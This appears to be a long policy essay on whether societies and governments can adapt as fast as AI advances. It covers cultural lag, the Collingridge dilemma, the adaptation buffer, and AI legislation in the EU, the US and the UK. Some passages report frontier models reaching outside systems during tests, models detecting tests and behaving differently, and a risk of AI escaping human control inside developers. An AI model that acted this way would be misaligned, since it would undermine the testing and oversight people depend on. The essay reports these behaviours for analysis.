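The guide also disputes the well-known comparison between ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users in two months, and earlier services such as Instagram and Netflix. Instagram wasn't much use until people's friends joined, and Netflix required a subscription. The guide adds that ChatGPT's growth soon slowed, with only 200 million users a year later. This is true, but the number then quadrupled in little more than a year. The guide's objection about depth of use is stronger than its objection about the number of users.

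**Delays that better AI cannot remove.** Programming is the best test of this premise because AI has advanced furthest there and firms have adopted it fastest. In Mounk's 2026 interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says that AI now writes most code, yet the number of employed software engineers is still growing. He divides their work into three roughly equal parts: deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering it, which includes checking it and taking responsibility for it. If AI wrote the code instantly, a project would still take about two-thirds as long. He says the other two parts have in fact expanded to fill the time saved.

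Mounk replied that AI might learn the outer parts as well, and that new companies could organise themselves around it from the start. New factories did this with electric motors. Narayanan's evidence shows that automating one task has not so far eliminated a job, but it cannot show that AI will never be able to do the other tasks. OpenAI's agents were already doing far better on the company's research tasks in October 2026 than in March.

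### Effects that need no wide adoption

A common reply is that software reaches its users much faster than motors did, because a company can update a chatbot for hundreds of millions of people in a day. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that "deployment is not diffusion". Their example is that reasoning models had been available in ChatGPT for almost a year, yet fewer than 1% of users chose them on a given day. But when GPT-5 arrived in August 2025, ChatGPT began choosing the model automatically, and the use of reasoning models rose sharply without users having to learn anything.

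Most of the economic argument still holds despite the reply, because changing a default does not reorganise a hospital. The reply matters more for effects that come directly from talking to a chatbot. The guide itself lists AI companions and the delusions of some heavy users among the effects that surprised most observers. It also acknowledges that instant deployment has taken away time to adjust. High prices and slow connections gave people years to get used to the internet before they had to decide how much to rely on it.

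The second premise has a bigger gap, because deploying AI need not take many people. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor accept that an attacker can skip the slow process by which organisations adopt AI. They were answering Thompson, who in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) agreed with them about jobs but thought AI's risks were abnormal. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability, and on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They note that programs for finding security flaws have outperformed unaided humans for years, and that defenders came to rely on them.

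This position is reasonable, but it makes slow diffusion a problem rather than a comfort. The essay lists schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as badly defended, and estimates that openly available models trail the best by months. Budgets and training will delay these institutions in adopting better defences, while an attacker only has to download a model. Slow diffusion therefore works against society in computer security, and Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect a smooth transition there without substantial investment.

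AI companies can also use their models without waiting for anyone else. Baily, Byrne and colleagues describe generative AI as both a general-purpose technology, like electricity, and an invention that makes research more efficient, like the microscope. Economies have taken a long time to absorb general-purpose technologies, but scientists can use a microscope as soon as they have one. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that a loop of self-improvement will begin within two to ten years and produce systems so capable that arguments based on slow diffusion no longer apply.

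Narayanan and Kapoor reply that self-improvement would not remove bottlenecks outside the AI system, such as regulation or the need to learn from real use. They concede in a footnote to the guide that they are more likely to be wrong if self-improvement happens, but in September 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to it. *At a glance*, a list of their essays, still summarises two case studies from August 2026 as early evidence that agents cannot do open-ended AI research. METR's finding that AI has been speeding up Anthropic's progress makes "nowhere close" look too strong, although people still lead the most important parts of that work. The two sides mostly agree about how slowly a typical firm changes, but disagree about whether a few AI companies could make that pace irrelevant.

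*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 forum essay, makes the simpler objection that gradual early effects do not prove that AI will keep behaving like past technologies. This is correct, and it limits what adoption surveys can show. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026) found that people are taking up AI in a way so ordinary as to be boring. Both can be right, because the objection is about what present adoption implies for the future.

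### Progress that users do not notice

Slow adoption gives societies time to prepare only if they know what is coming. According to Transformer, OpenAI was finding by late 2025 that better models made little difference to the average ChatGPT user, because existing models already handled the average question. The largest gains were in coding agents, which most people, including journalists and policymakers, never use. A politician who judges AI by asking a chatbot everyday questions could reasonably conclude that little has changed.

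People could see electricity's progress where they lived and worked, but AI's progress can be less visible. A company can use a much stronger system for months before the public can use it, and most people may then use it for the same things as before. Adoption surveys cannot detect this, since someone who asked ChatGPT one question a week in 2023 and still does so counts as a user in both years.

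Narayanan told Mounk in 2026 that he still expects the transformation to take decades. He also said that research and policy took well over a decade to catch up with the effects of social media, and that governments will have to respond faster this time. The fourth step of his argument therefore requires both slow diffusion and institutions that notice problems early and act while most firms are still working out what to do with AI.

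## What it means for a society to be unprepared

A society is unprepared for a particular harm if it can neither prevent serious damage in the time it has nor repair the damage afterwards. Most laws, schools and firms change more slowly than AI does, but that alone does not make a society unprepared. Writers have described this problem since at least 1922, in ways that sound alike but call for different remedies.

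### Cultural lag

The American sociologist William Ogburn thought that the parts of a culture depend on one another but change at different speeds. In *Social Change* (1922), he distinguished "material culture", such as machines and factories, from the "adaptive culture" of laws, customs and beliefs that people use to manage it. When machines change first, the old laws often stay in force for years, though they fit the new conditions less well. He called this delay a cultural lag.

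Ogburn's main test case was industrial accidents. An injured worker could sue a careless employer, and Ogburn thought this system was tolerable while work was done by hand and accidents were rare. Factories and railways made accidents common, but American courts did not hold an employer liable if the worker had accepted the risks of the job, was partly at fault, or was hurt through a fellow worker's mistake. Workmen's compensation laws replaced most of these lawsuits with almost automatic payments based on the injury. Ogburn judged that the United States had needed such laws since some time between 1850 and 1870, but most industrial states adopted them only around 1915, about half a century late. If the 1913 death rate also held in earlier years, about 300,000 men died in industrial accidents between 1870 and 1910.

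The start date of this lag depends on Ogburn's opinion of when the laws *should* have changed, although its end date is a matter of record. He used 1870 partly because the census had no comparable figures on occupations before then. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* argues that the idea stayed popular because it let social scientists take sides while appearing to measure something. Osborne, in *Cultural Lag Does Not Exist*, also objects to Ogburn's selection of cases and his assumption that societies progress. These criticisms are fair, but Ogburn's own data allow a better measure. Germany and Austria passed compensation laws in the 1880s, about 30 years before most American states, so governments of that time were clearly able to pass them.

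Ogburn thought people could adapt before a technology changed, but only with a very high degree of planning and prediction. If inventions kept coming faster, he expected lags in adapting to pile up, perhaps until a revolution changed many institutions at once.

### Future shock and the dilemma of control

The American writer Alvin Toffler, in *Future Shock* (1970), was more concerned with individuals than with institutions. He had coined the term "future shock" five years earlier for the stress and disorientation people suffer when too much changes in too short a time. APF Compass' *Future Shock Revisited* (2015) quotes a fuller definition, in which change overloads both the body's ability to adapt and the person's ability to make decisions. Toffler compared it to culture shock, with the difference that a traveller can go home. He measured the speed of change against the speed at which people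 can respond, rather than comparing the speeds of different parts of society as Ogburn had. On this view, rapid change can be harmful even if each change is an improvement.

Toffler considered future shock a real sickness and warned of a "massive adaptational breakdown" if people did not learn to control the pace of change. No such breakdown came in the three decades he was writing about. The reviewer in APF Compass thinks people proved more adaptable than Toffler expected. Gioia points out in *In 1970, Alvin Toffler Predicted the Rise of Future Shock* that the upheavals of the 1960s came mostly from people, not machines. Toffler's idea is still a useful reminder that new rules and school subjects are also changes people have to absorb.

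David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a different difficulty in 1980, which he called the dilemma of control. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote, in a passage quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018). By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) explains his example, the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could predict how cars would affect the air. Later the pollution was obvious, but so many other technologies depended on the car that it was hard to change. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, adds that by this stage many people have an interest in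 keeping a technology as it is, and they obstruct attempts to control it.

### The pacing problem

*The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) uses the term "pacing problem" for the failure of law and ethics to keep up with technology. For example, a privacy rule written around current products may soon fail to cover newer ones. The book's introduction concludes that simply accepting this gap would do too much harm. Judges and regulators cannot apply even good principles well if they do not understand the facts.

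Technology Liberation Front calls Collingridge's dilemma, in a sense, a restatement of the pacing problem. The two overlap, but a parliament that could pass any law within a day would have no pacing problem, and in 1908 it still would not have known what to write about cars. The remedies for the four problems also differ:

| Problem | What falls behind | Would slower technology help? | Would faster lawmaking help? |
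|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural lag | Laws, customs and beliefs | Yes | Yes, but customs and beliefs must change too |
| Future shock | People's ability to cope | Yes | No, it could add to the strain |
| Dilemma of control | Knowledge at first, then the power to change course | Only if people learn more before they depend on the technology | Not until someone knows what to change |
| Pacing problem | Law and ethics | Yes | Yes |

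All four could apply to AI at once. A government might regulate chatbots just as people move on to agents, while nobody yet knows which uses of agents will do the most harm.

### Avoidance, defence and remedy

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ask what a society can do if it takes as given what AI can do and who has access to it. They distinguish this from changing the AI itself, for example by training a model to refuse dangerous requests. Such safeguards help, but some developers leave them out and some users remove them. They also get harder to enforce as more organisations become able to train powerful models. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more compute than GPT-3.

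Harm from AI usually follows a sequence. Someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes initial harm, and wider damage follows. Adaptation can interrupt the last three steps. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into giving away access to secret files. The company can make the attack harder to attempt by hiding its staff's contact details, which Bernardi and colleagues call avoidance. It can make the attack less likely to succeed by training staff and restricting access to the files, which is defence. It can also put false documents among the real ones to make a theft less damaging, which is remedy. The company can take all these measures without knowing which model the criminal has.

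To find such measures, people have to repeatedly assess the risks, choose responses, put them in place and check whether they work. Bernardi and colleagues call a society resilient if it does this well. By that standard, a society can be well prepared for a harm even if it has no specific plan for it. But knowing about a harm is not enough. Societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

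### How far AI advances before a response arrives

A simple model shows why response time matters. Suppose a response takes L months from the time people could first notice a problem, and AI capability doubles every T months. By the time the response is in place, capability has grown by a factor of

2^(L/T)

The table uses METR's long-run doubling time for time horizons and the faster pace since early 2025. The period in the first row is about how long Stack Overflow took to ban ChatGPT's answers.

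| Response time | Growth if capability doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 1.02-fold | 1.03-fold |
| 1 year | 3.3-fold | 8-fold |
| 3 years | 35-fold | 512-fold |
| 5 years | 380-fold | about 33,000-fold |

Accelerating AI progress makes an institution less adequate even if it works exactly as well as before. If AI capability doubles every seven months, an institution that takes three years to respond faces about 35-fold growth each time, so its lag stays constant. If the doubling time drops to four months, the institution has to respond in under 21 months to face the same growth.

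These factors measure capability, and harm does not necessarily grow with it. Some harms have an upper limit. If one person in five already falls for a certain kind of fraudulent email, perfect emails could fool at most five times as many people. Some old laws also still apply, since fraud is illegal no matter how well a machine writes. And if defenders use the same models as attackers, both may improve 35-fold with little change in how often attacks succeed.

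Other harms appear suddenly once AI crosses a threshold. Suppose a certain attack takes a skilled person 40 hours, and models can do one-hour tasks when work on a three-year response begins. If the length of task they can do doubles every seven months, they reach 35 hours by the time the response is ready, so the attack is still slightly out of reach and has done no harm. If it doubles every four months, they reach 40 hours after about 21 months, which leaves a serious danger unaddressed for more than a year. Judging whether a three-year response is too slow therefore requires knowing where such thresholds lie, which is much harder than measuring the doubling time.

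### The adaptation buffer

The model measures time from when people could first notice a problem, which may be well before most people can cause it. The policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between the two an "adaptation buffer". When a frontier AI model first acquires a dangerous skill, only a few companies have such a model, so others can see what criminals will soon be able to do and prepare for it. Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that using this time well is more realistic than trying to keep dangerous models away from criminals forever.

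Her main reason is that any capability quickly gets cheaper. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later, Bernardi and colleagues report, the company Mosaic said it could offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. At that rate, costs fall a hundredfold in four years. More recent estimates are that training becomes six times as efficient each year and that a dollar buys 49% more computing power each year. At those rates, the same fall takes just over two years. So faster progress in algorithms shortens the buffer as well as the doubling time. The buffer can also end immediately if a company publishes a capable model for anyone to download.

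If a response takes three years and the buffer lasts six months, society is unprotected for two and a half years, even if work on the response begins as soon as the buffer opens. Toner suggests lengthening the buffer by delaying the capability's wide release or by forecasting the capability before any model has it. In 2025 she judged that the buffer had already opened for AI that helps novices make known pathogens, and she wanted work on defences to start at once.

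She acknowledges that the idea has limits. She is pessimistic about society's chances if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, together with economic and political turmoil. The buffer also applies to people misusing AI, not to AI systems escaping human control. A frontier model that escaped control could do harm inside the company that built it, in which case there would be no buffer.

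### Slower but not unprepared

A society can adapt much more slowly than a technology improves without being unprepared in any important sense. Chess is an example. In 1997 it took IBM's specialised supercomputer Deep Blue to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. By 2006 a program on an ordinary desktop computer could beat his successor. This fast change did little harm. Governments did nothing about it and didn't need to, because the main problem was cheating, and chess already had rules against outside help.

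Carbon dioxide shows the opposite. Its concentration in the air has risen by only about half since before the industrial revolution, and it still rises by less than 1% a year. The Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that doubling it would warm the planet by several degrees, yet governments signed their first global climate treaty only in 1992. By then whole economies ran on coal, oil and gas, much as Collingridge would have predicted, and much of the carbon dioxide they emit stays in the air for centuries. Societies were unprepared because it was hard to change course and undo the damage, not because the change was fast.

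The COVID-19 vaccines are the best recent case for improvisation. Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus in January 2020, and Britain approved the first fully tested vaccine on 2 December, less than 11 months later. The previous record for a new vaccine was about four years. Nobody had planned for this particular virus, but researchers could improvise quickly because they had already spent years working on related viruses and on the method behind the vaccine.

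Even so, the virus spread far faster than countries could develop a vaccine. In Italy that March, infections were doubling every few days. Countries were short of masks and tests, and governments had recorded about 1.8 million deaths by the end of the year. So the same societies were well prepared to develop a vaccine but badly prepared for the first wave. Asking whether a society is "ready for AI" in general makes little sense, because it may be ready for more convincing fraud but not for attacks on its power grid.

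### Two objections to preparing

Some adaptation happens without a plan. People learn to distrust a new kind of scam, firms drop tools that fail, and courts extend old laws to new cases. Bernardi and colleagues accept this, but their example of pedestrian deaths in Britain shows its limits. Deaths fell partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns, not only because people walked more carefully.

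Ogburn's example of workplace accidents is a harder test, because American courts and state legislatures did gradually change the old rules during the lag, though this did not help most workers much. Even after New York reformed its law, insurance companies paid for only about one in eight of the injuries reported to them. When compensation laws made accidents expensive for employers, safety campaigns followed almost at once, and the accident rate in a large group of iron and steel plants fell by about half between 1912 and 1917. The laws were probably not the only cause, but employers could have made the same improvements in the preceding decades and had little reason to.

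Unplanned adaptation works best when harms are small, frequent and easy to see, and when the people who suffer them can also prevent them. Many of AI's everyday faults, such as made-up facts in a chatbot's answers, fit this description. Unplanned adaptation is less suited to an attack on a water supply, where the first failure could be a disaster and the victims have no say in how the utility protects itself.

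**Preparing early can lock in mistakes for decades.** In 1958, when scientists thought few chemicals caused cancer, the US Congress passed the Delaney Clause, which banned any food additive that caused cancer in animals. Researchers later found that many chemicals cause cancer in animals at high doses. Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks, but courts held them to the wording, and Congress did not exempt pesticide residues until 1996. Mistaken preparation can also take a lot of money and effort. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute warns against treating AI like nuclear weapons, whose control has required an international agency, decades of diplomacy and military confrontation. Inspectors can look for enriched uranium, but AI has no physical bottleneck that is as easy to monitor.

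Collingridge assumed ignorance from the start, so he answered this objection by recommending measures that are easy to reverse. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), list his other suggestions, such as keeping several technical options open and favouring systems that still work when something goes wrong. They note that scholars often cite his dilemma but rarely engage with the rest of his argument.

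Croy objected that if nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could estimate the cost of monitoring and correcting it either. Collingridge's advice to keep technologies easy to change therefore could not tell anyone how much to spend on doing so without some prediction. But Croy also observed that for most technologies, people are neither completely ignorant of the effects nor certain to learn about them too late. Even in 1990, people could forecast the effects of electric cars far better than anyone in 1908 could forecast those of the first cars.

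Misuse of AI is more like the electric car, because tests of frontier models show what cheaper models will probably be able to do later. A society can also prepare in ways that do not require an exact forecast. Backup power keeps a hospital running whether a hacker or a storm cuts off the electricity, and a stock of protective equipment is useful in any epidemic. These measures cost money and may sit unused for years, but they do not commit a society to one theory of how AI will develop. The second objection is much stronger against detailed rules for the technology itself, which can be wrong from the start and, as the Delaney Clause showed, can take decades to correct.

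## How fast laws and governments have responded

Governments drafted some rules for generative AI within five months of ChatGPT's release and announced testing institutes within a year. The first binding duties in Europe and the United States began to apply 26 months after the release, and the EU's duties for high-risk uses will start at least 60 months after it. Laws have therefore lagged behind AI, though writing them has seldom caused most of the delay.

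### Europe's AI Act

The European Commission proposed its AI Act on 21 April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT came out. The Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, such as rating citizens on their social behaviour, and sets duties for "high-risk" uses such as ranking job applicants or deciding who gets credit. The European Commission's *AI Act* explains that existing law was not enough because people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision, so a rejected applicant can hardly tell whether the decision was unfair.

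The proposal's 108 pages used the word "chatbot" only once, according to Reuters' *Behind EU lawmakers' challenge to rein in ChatGPT and generative AI* (2023). As late as February 2023, Dragoș Tudorache, one of the members of the European Parliament in charge of the text, said it would not cover generative AI in depth. In April he and a small group of colleagues rewrote the draft in 11 days, adding a duty to disclose the copyrighted material used in training. They could move fast because they already had a bill to amend and left out a more divisive idea, making companies ask copyright holders for permission.

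The table shows months since the proposal and since ChatGPT's release. The dates come from the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2024) and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

| Date | Step | Months since proposal | Months since ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | 0 | – |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adopts its position | 26 | 6 |
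| 9 December 2023 | Parliament and Council reach a deal | 32 | 12 |
| 1 August 2024 | Act enters into force | 39 | 20 |
| 2 February 2025 | First bans apply | 45 | 26 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose models apply | 51 | 32 |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission can fine those makers | 63 | 44 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties apply to stand-alone systems | 79 | 60 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties apply to AI in products such as lifts and toys | 87 | 68 |

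General-purpose models, such as GPT-4, can be used for many different tasks. Their makers must now document them and publish a summary of the training content. This duty originated in 11 days of drafting in April 2023. It became binding 27 months later, and the European Commission could not fine companies for ignoring it until a year after that.

The high-risk duties were originally due on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because the technical standards that tell companies how to comply and the national authorities that enforce the rules were both late. The Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) dates the Commission's proposal for the delay to 19 November 2025. The delay became law on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. This shows that the EU can pass an AI law in about eight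 months, at least when a deadline is close and the main change spares companies work.

The EU postponed the first of these duties by 16 months. In that time, AI capability would grow about fivefold if it doubled every seven months, and 16-fold if it doubled every four. The delay does not make the rules obsolete, because the high-risk duties depend on what people use a system for, not on how capable it is. But it does leave job applicants without these protections for longer.

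A transitional rule could matter more than the delay. According to Legal 500, systems on the market before the new dates are exempt from the high-risk duties unless their design changes significantly. A company could launch recruitment software in November 2027 and keep selling the same version to private employers for years. How much protection this removes will depend on whether putting a newer language model in such software counts as a significant change.

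### American states and the fight over pre-emption

The United States has no federal law on the safety of frontier AI, so the states have acted first. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports an industry group's count of 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, 131 of which became law.

California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act on 29 September 2025 (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). The law took effect on 1 January 2026, 37 months after ChatGPT's release. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require standardised safety disclosures from developers of frontier models.

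New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The governor signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it, and in March 2026 they brought it closer to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year and a half after the first vote. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* reports that large developers will have to publish their safety protocols and tell the state about any serious incident within 72 hours. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that a new office in the state's financial regulator can write further rules.

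In Washington, the main dispute has been over whether federal law should override state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on such laws. In December, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that a year of attempts to override state laws produced no statute.

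Legal and political pressure may have led states to weaken or drop AI legislation. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a lighter version in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department. In Utah, a bill on frontier AI passed a state House committee without dissent. It failed in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

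In October 2025, Transformer's *A deal not worth making* argued against a broad bargain but suggested a narrow compromise, in which Congress would pass safety rules for frontier AI and override only state laws on the same subjects. The FRONTIER Act, which two members of the House introduced in July 2026, takes roughly that form. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bill's Democratic author is now rewriting it to override only state laws weaker than its own rules.

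Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, told a panel in December that some state laws require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal data they need to do so. On the same panel, Doug Fiefia, who wrote Utah's bill, objected to a proposed three-year freeze on state laws. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Schruers's example supports having one good federal law, but a freeze without such a law would leave nobody able to respond to a new risk.

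These bills also show how quickly a technical definition can become outdated. The FRONTIER Act and Utah's bill both apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, but Kaplan disclosed that some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 were trained with fewer. Bengio and colleagues had warned about such thresholds in February, because developers can also improve a model by letting it use more computing power while it answers. The bills would still cover a company that trains even one model above the threshold, but a developer that kept all its models below it could reach the frontier without any of these duties.

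### The White House accord

The administration chose a voluntary agreement instead of a statute. On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new name for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control:

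1. The company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and makes sure they do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and sees that problems get fixed.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the deadlines the companies accepted on 3 December. They are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim for the board committee to meet by the same date.

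The passage about break-ins came after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI admitted that their models had reached outside systems during tests. Anthropic disclosed its first such case at the end of July. If the companies keep to the timetable, they will have auditors five months after that disclosure, which is fast.

They could agree so quickly because the accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it sets up no common auditor or single method of testing, so a company can choose who checks it and how. In June Trump had ordered another voluntary scheme, in which the government would examine frontier models before release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the accord as a shift from that scheme towards "self-policing". The policy could change again, as a federal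 task force is due to report in early February on AI's risks and opportunities.

### Waiting for other countries

On 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. According to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026), Burnham indicated that an international agreement should come before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had requested in September.

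There are good reasons for this order. Bengio and colleagues point out that AI built in one country can do harm in another, and that companies may move to wherever the rules are weakest. But Britain's timetable now depends on other governments.

The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person deciding on each attack, show how long international agreement can take. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that governments discussed these weapons for 13 years before agreeing in Geneva, on 21 November 2026, to start developing rules. Experts have two more years to write a text, which would bring the total to about 15 years, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The forum works by consensus, so a few reluctant countries can hold up the rest. Weapons are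 an unusually hard subject because the countries that would have to accept limits are often the ones developing the technology. They would have to give up much less under an agreement to share reports of AI incidents.

### What made some responses quick

At the end of March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's launch, Italy's data protection authority used the EU's existing privacy law to order OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy and restored it four weeks later, with clearer privacy information and a form for objecting to the use of one's data in training. China's internet regulator, which could issue binding rules without a vote in parliament, published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023 and put the final version into force on 15 August, less than nine months after ChatGPT's release.

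Britain and the United States announced government institutes for testing AI in early November 2023, around the international summit at Bletchley Park and 11 months after ChatGPT's release. Neither country needed a new law, because both governments set up their institutes inside existing departments. The British one grew out of a task force formed earlier that year, and AI companies agreed to let testers try their models. But without legal powers, testers depend on what companies are willing to show them, and a new government can change an institute's purpose as easily as the previous one created it. In 2025, both governments removed the word "safety" from their institutes' names.

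The EU's ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent was nearly as quick. Negotiators added it to the law that postponed the high-risk duties, and it applies from December 2026, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*. A company breaks the ban if it sells a system meant for this purpose, or if its system foreseeably produces such images and lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. This wording lets the ban apply before anyone has written a detailed technical standard. The harm was also easy to see, and few people would defend it.

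In all these cases, governments used something they already had, such as a regulator, a department or a half-finished bill. The need for new standards and new authorities in 27 countries delayed the high-risk duties.

### What governments can know

Responding quickly helps only if governments know what to act on. Bengio and colleagues write that governments facing the "evidence dilemma", whether to act on a risk before the evidence is clear, have little information to go on. AI companies keep private much of what they know about a model's training data, safety problems and internal test results, and training a comparable model to check those results would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

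Even full access would leave regulators with some uncertainty, because tests before release are a poor guide to how models behave afterwards. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models then made errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice 10 to 30 percentage points more often. They still scored about as well as before on standard benchmarks, so a regulator who looked only at those scores would have seen no reason to reject them. Models have also become better at detecting tests, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour after release.

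Governments can partly escape the dilemma by passing laws that produce evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that China, the EU and the United States have begun introducing measures such as incident reporting, published safety plans and whistleblower protection. California's and New York's laws are mostly of this kind. They cost companies much less than a licensing system would, and lawmakers can tighten or drop them as they learn more. It is too early to know how useful the reports will be, and a company may leave out the most important information, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's assessment.

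### Why readiness rankings say little about harm

Two well-known indices rank countries by how ready they are for AI. The International Monetary Fund's 2024 AI Preparedness Index scores 174 economies from 0 to 1, averaging four areas: digital infrastructure, human capital and labour-market policy, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. Singapore, Denmark and the United States score highest. The 2024 Government AI Readiness Index, from the British consultancy Oxford Insights, ranks 188 governments using 40 indicators on government, the technology sector, and data and infrastructure. The United States came first, largely because of its technology companies, and Singapore came second.

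Most of these indicators measure how well a country could use AI. Internet access, science graduates and research spending help a hospital adopt a diagnostic system, but they do not show whether the hospital could keep working after an AI-assisted attack on its computers. The IMF's regulation score is more relevant to preparedness, since it covers how well a country's laws adapt to digital business and how effectively its government works. Its measure of social safety nets is also relevant to people who lose their jobs. But neither the IMF's index nor the 2024 Oxford index measures whether officials can inspect a frontier model or how quickly they respond to a new threat. In 2025, Oxford Insights added resilience as one of its index's six categories.

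A country can lead the Oxford index and still be unprepared for a particular harm. The United States ranked first even though it had no federal law requiring developers to report dangerous failures.

### Is the law failing, or is it right to wait?

The argument that law is failing rests mainly on dates. When negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, the best model METR had tested had a time horizon of under four minutes. By February 2026 the longest horizon was about 12 hours, some 200 times as long, and the Act's duties for high-risk systems were still almost two years away. On this view, the White House accord is a sign of weakness, because governments turn to promises when they cannot pass laws in time.

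Others think new AI laws matter less than they seem to, because general laws on fraud, liability and consumer protection already cover AI. In November 2022 an Air Canada chatbot gave a customer wrong information about refunds on fares for bereaved travellers. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay, without needing a law on AI. Waiting can also prevent mistakes. Colorado passed its AI law early and had to rewrite it two years later.

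Europe's postponement adds only weak support to the case for waiting. The EU's stated reason was that the standards and authorities were not ready, not that the duties were misguided. If the EU had waited until 2026 to pass the Act, the standards and authorities would probably have been ready even later.

General laws work well when a victim knows who caused the harm and money can make up for it, as in the airline case. Bengio and colleagues doubt that liability law will work as well for many other harms from AI. A victim may be unable to trace the damage to a design choice that only the developer knows about, and the developer, the company that built the application and the user can each blame the others. Ogburn's factory workers also had a general right to sue, but for half a century it helped most of them little. Lawsuits protect even less against a disaster too large for any company to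 pay for.

For harms like these, governments need information before anything goes wrong, and only a few new laws require companies to provide it. California's took effect 37 months after ChatGPT's release, and New York's will take effect 49 months after it. Both require little of companies, and neither requires a licence to build a frontier model, so more demanding laws will probably take longer.

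## How work, schools and computer security have coped

Most employers, teachers and security staff have had to deal with AI before any new laws set rules for it. Schools reacted within weeks of ChatGPT's release, but researchers still know little about which uses help students learn. It took almost three years for a large study to find a clear warning sign in the labour market, and economists still disagree about its cause. Security agencies issued warnings roughly three months after criminals began using a new kind of AI tool in 2026. Most of the attacks they saw exploited weaknesses that organisations had known how to fix for years.

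### Call centres and first jobs

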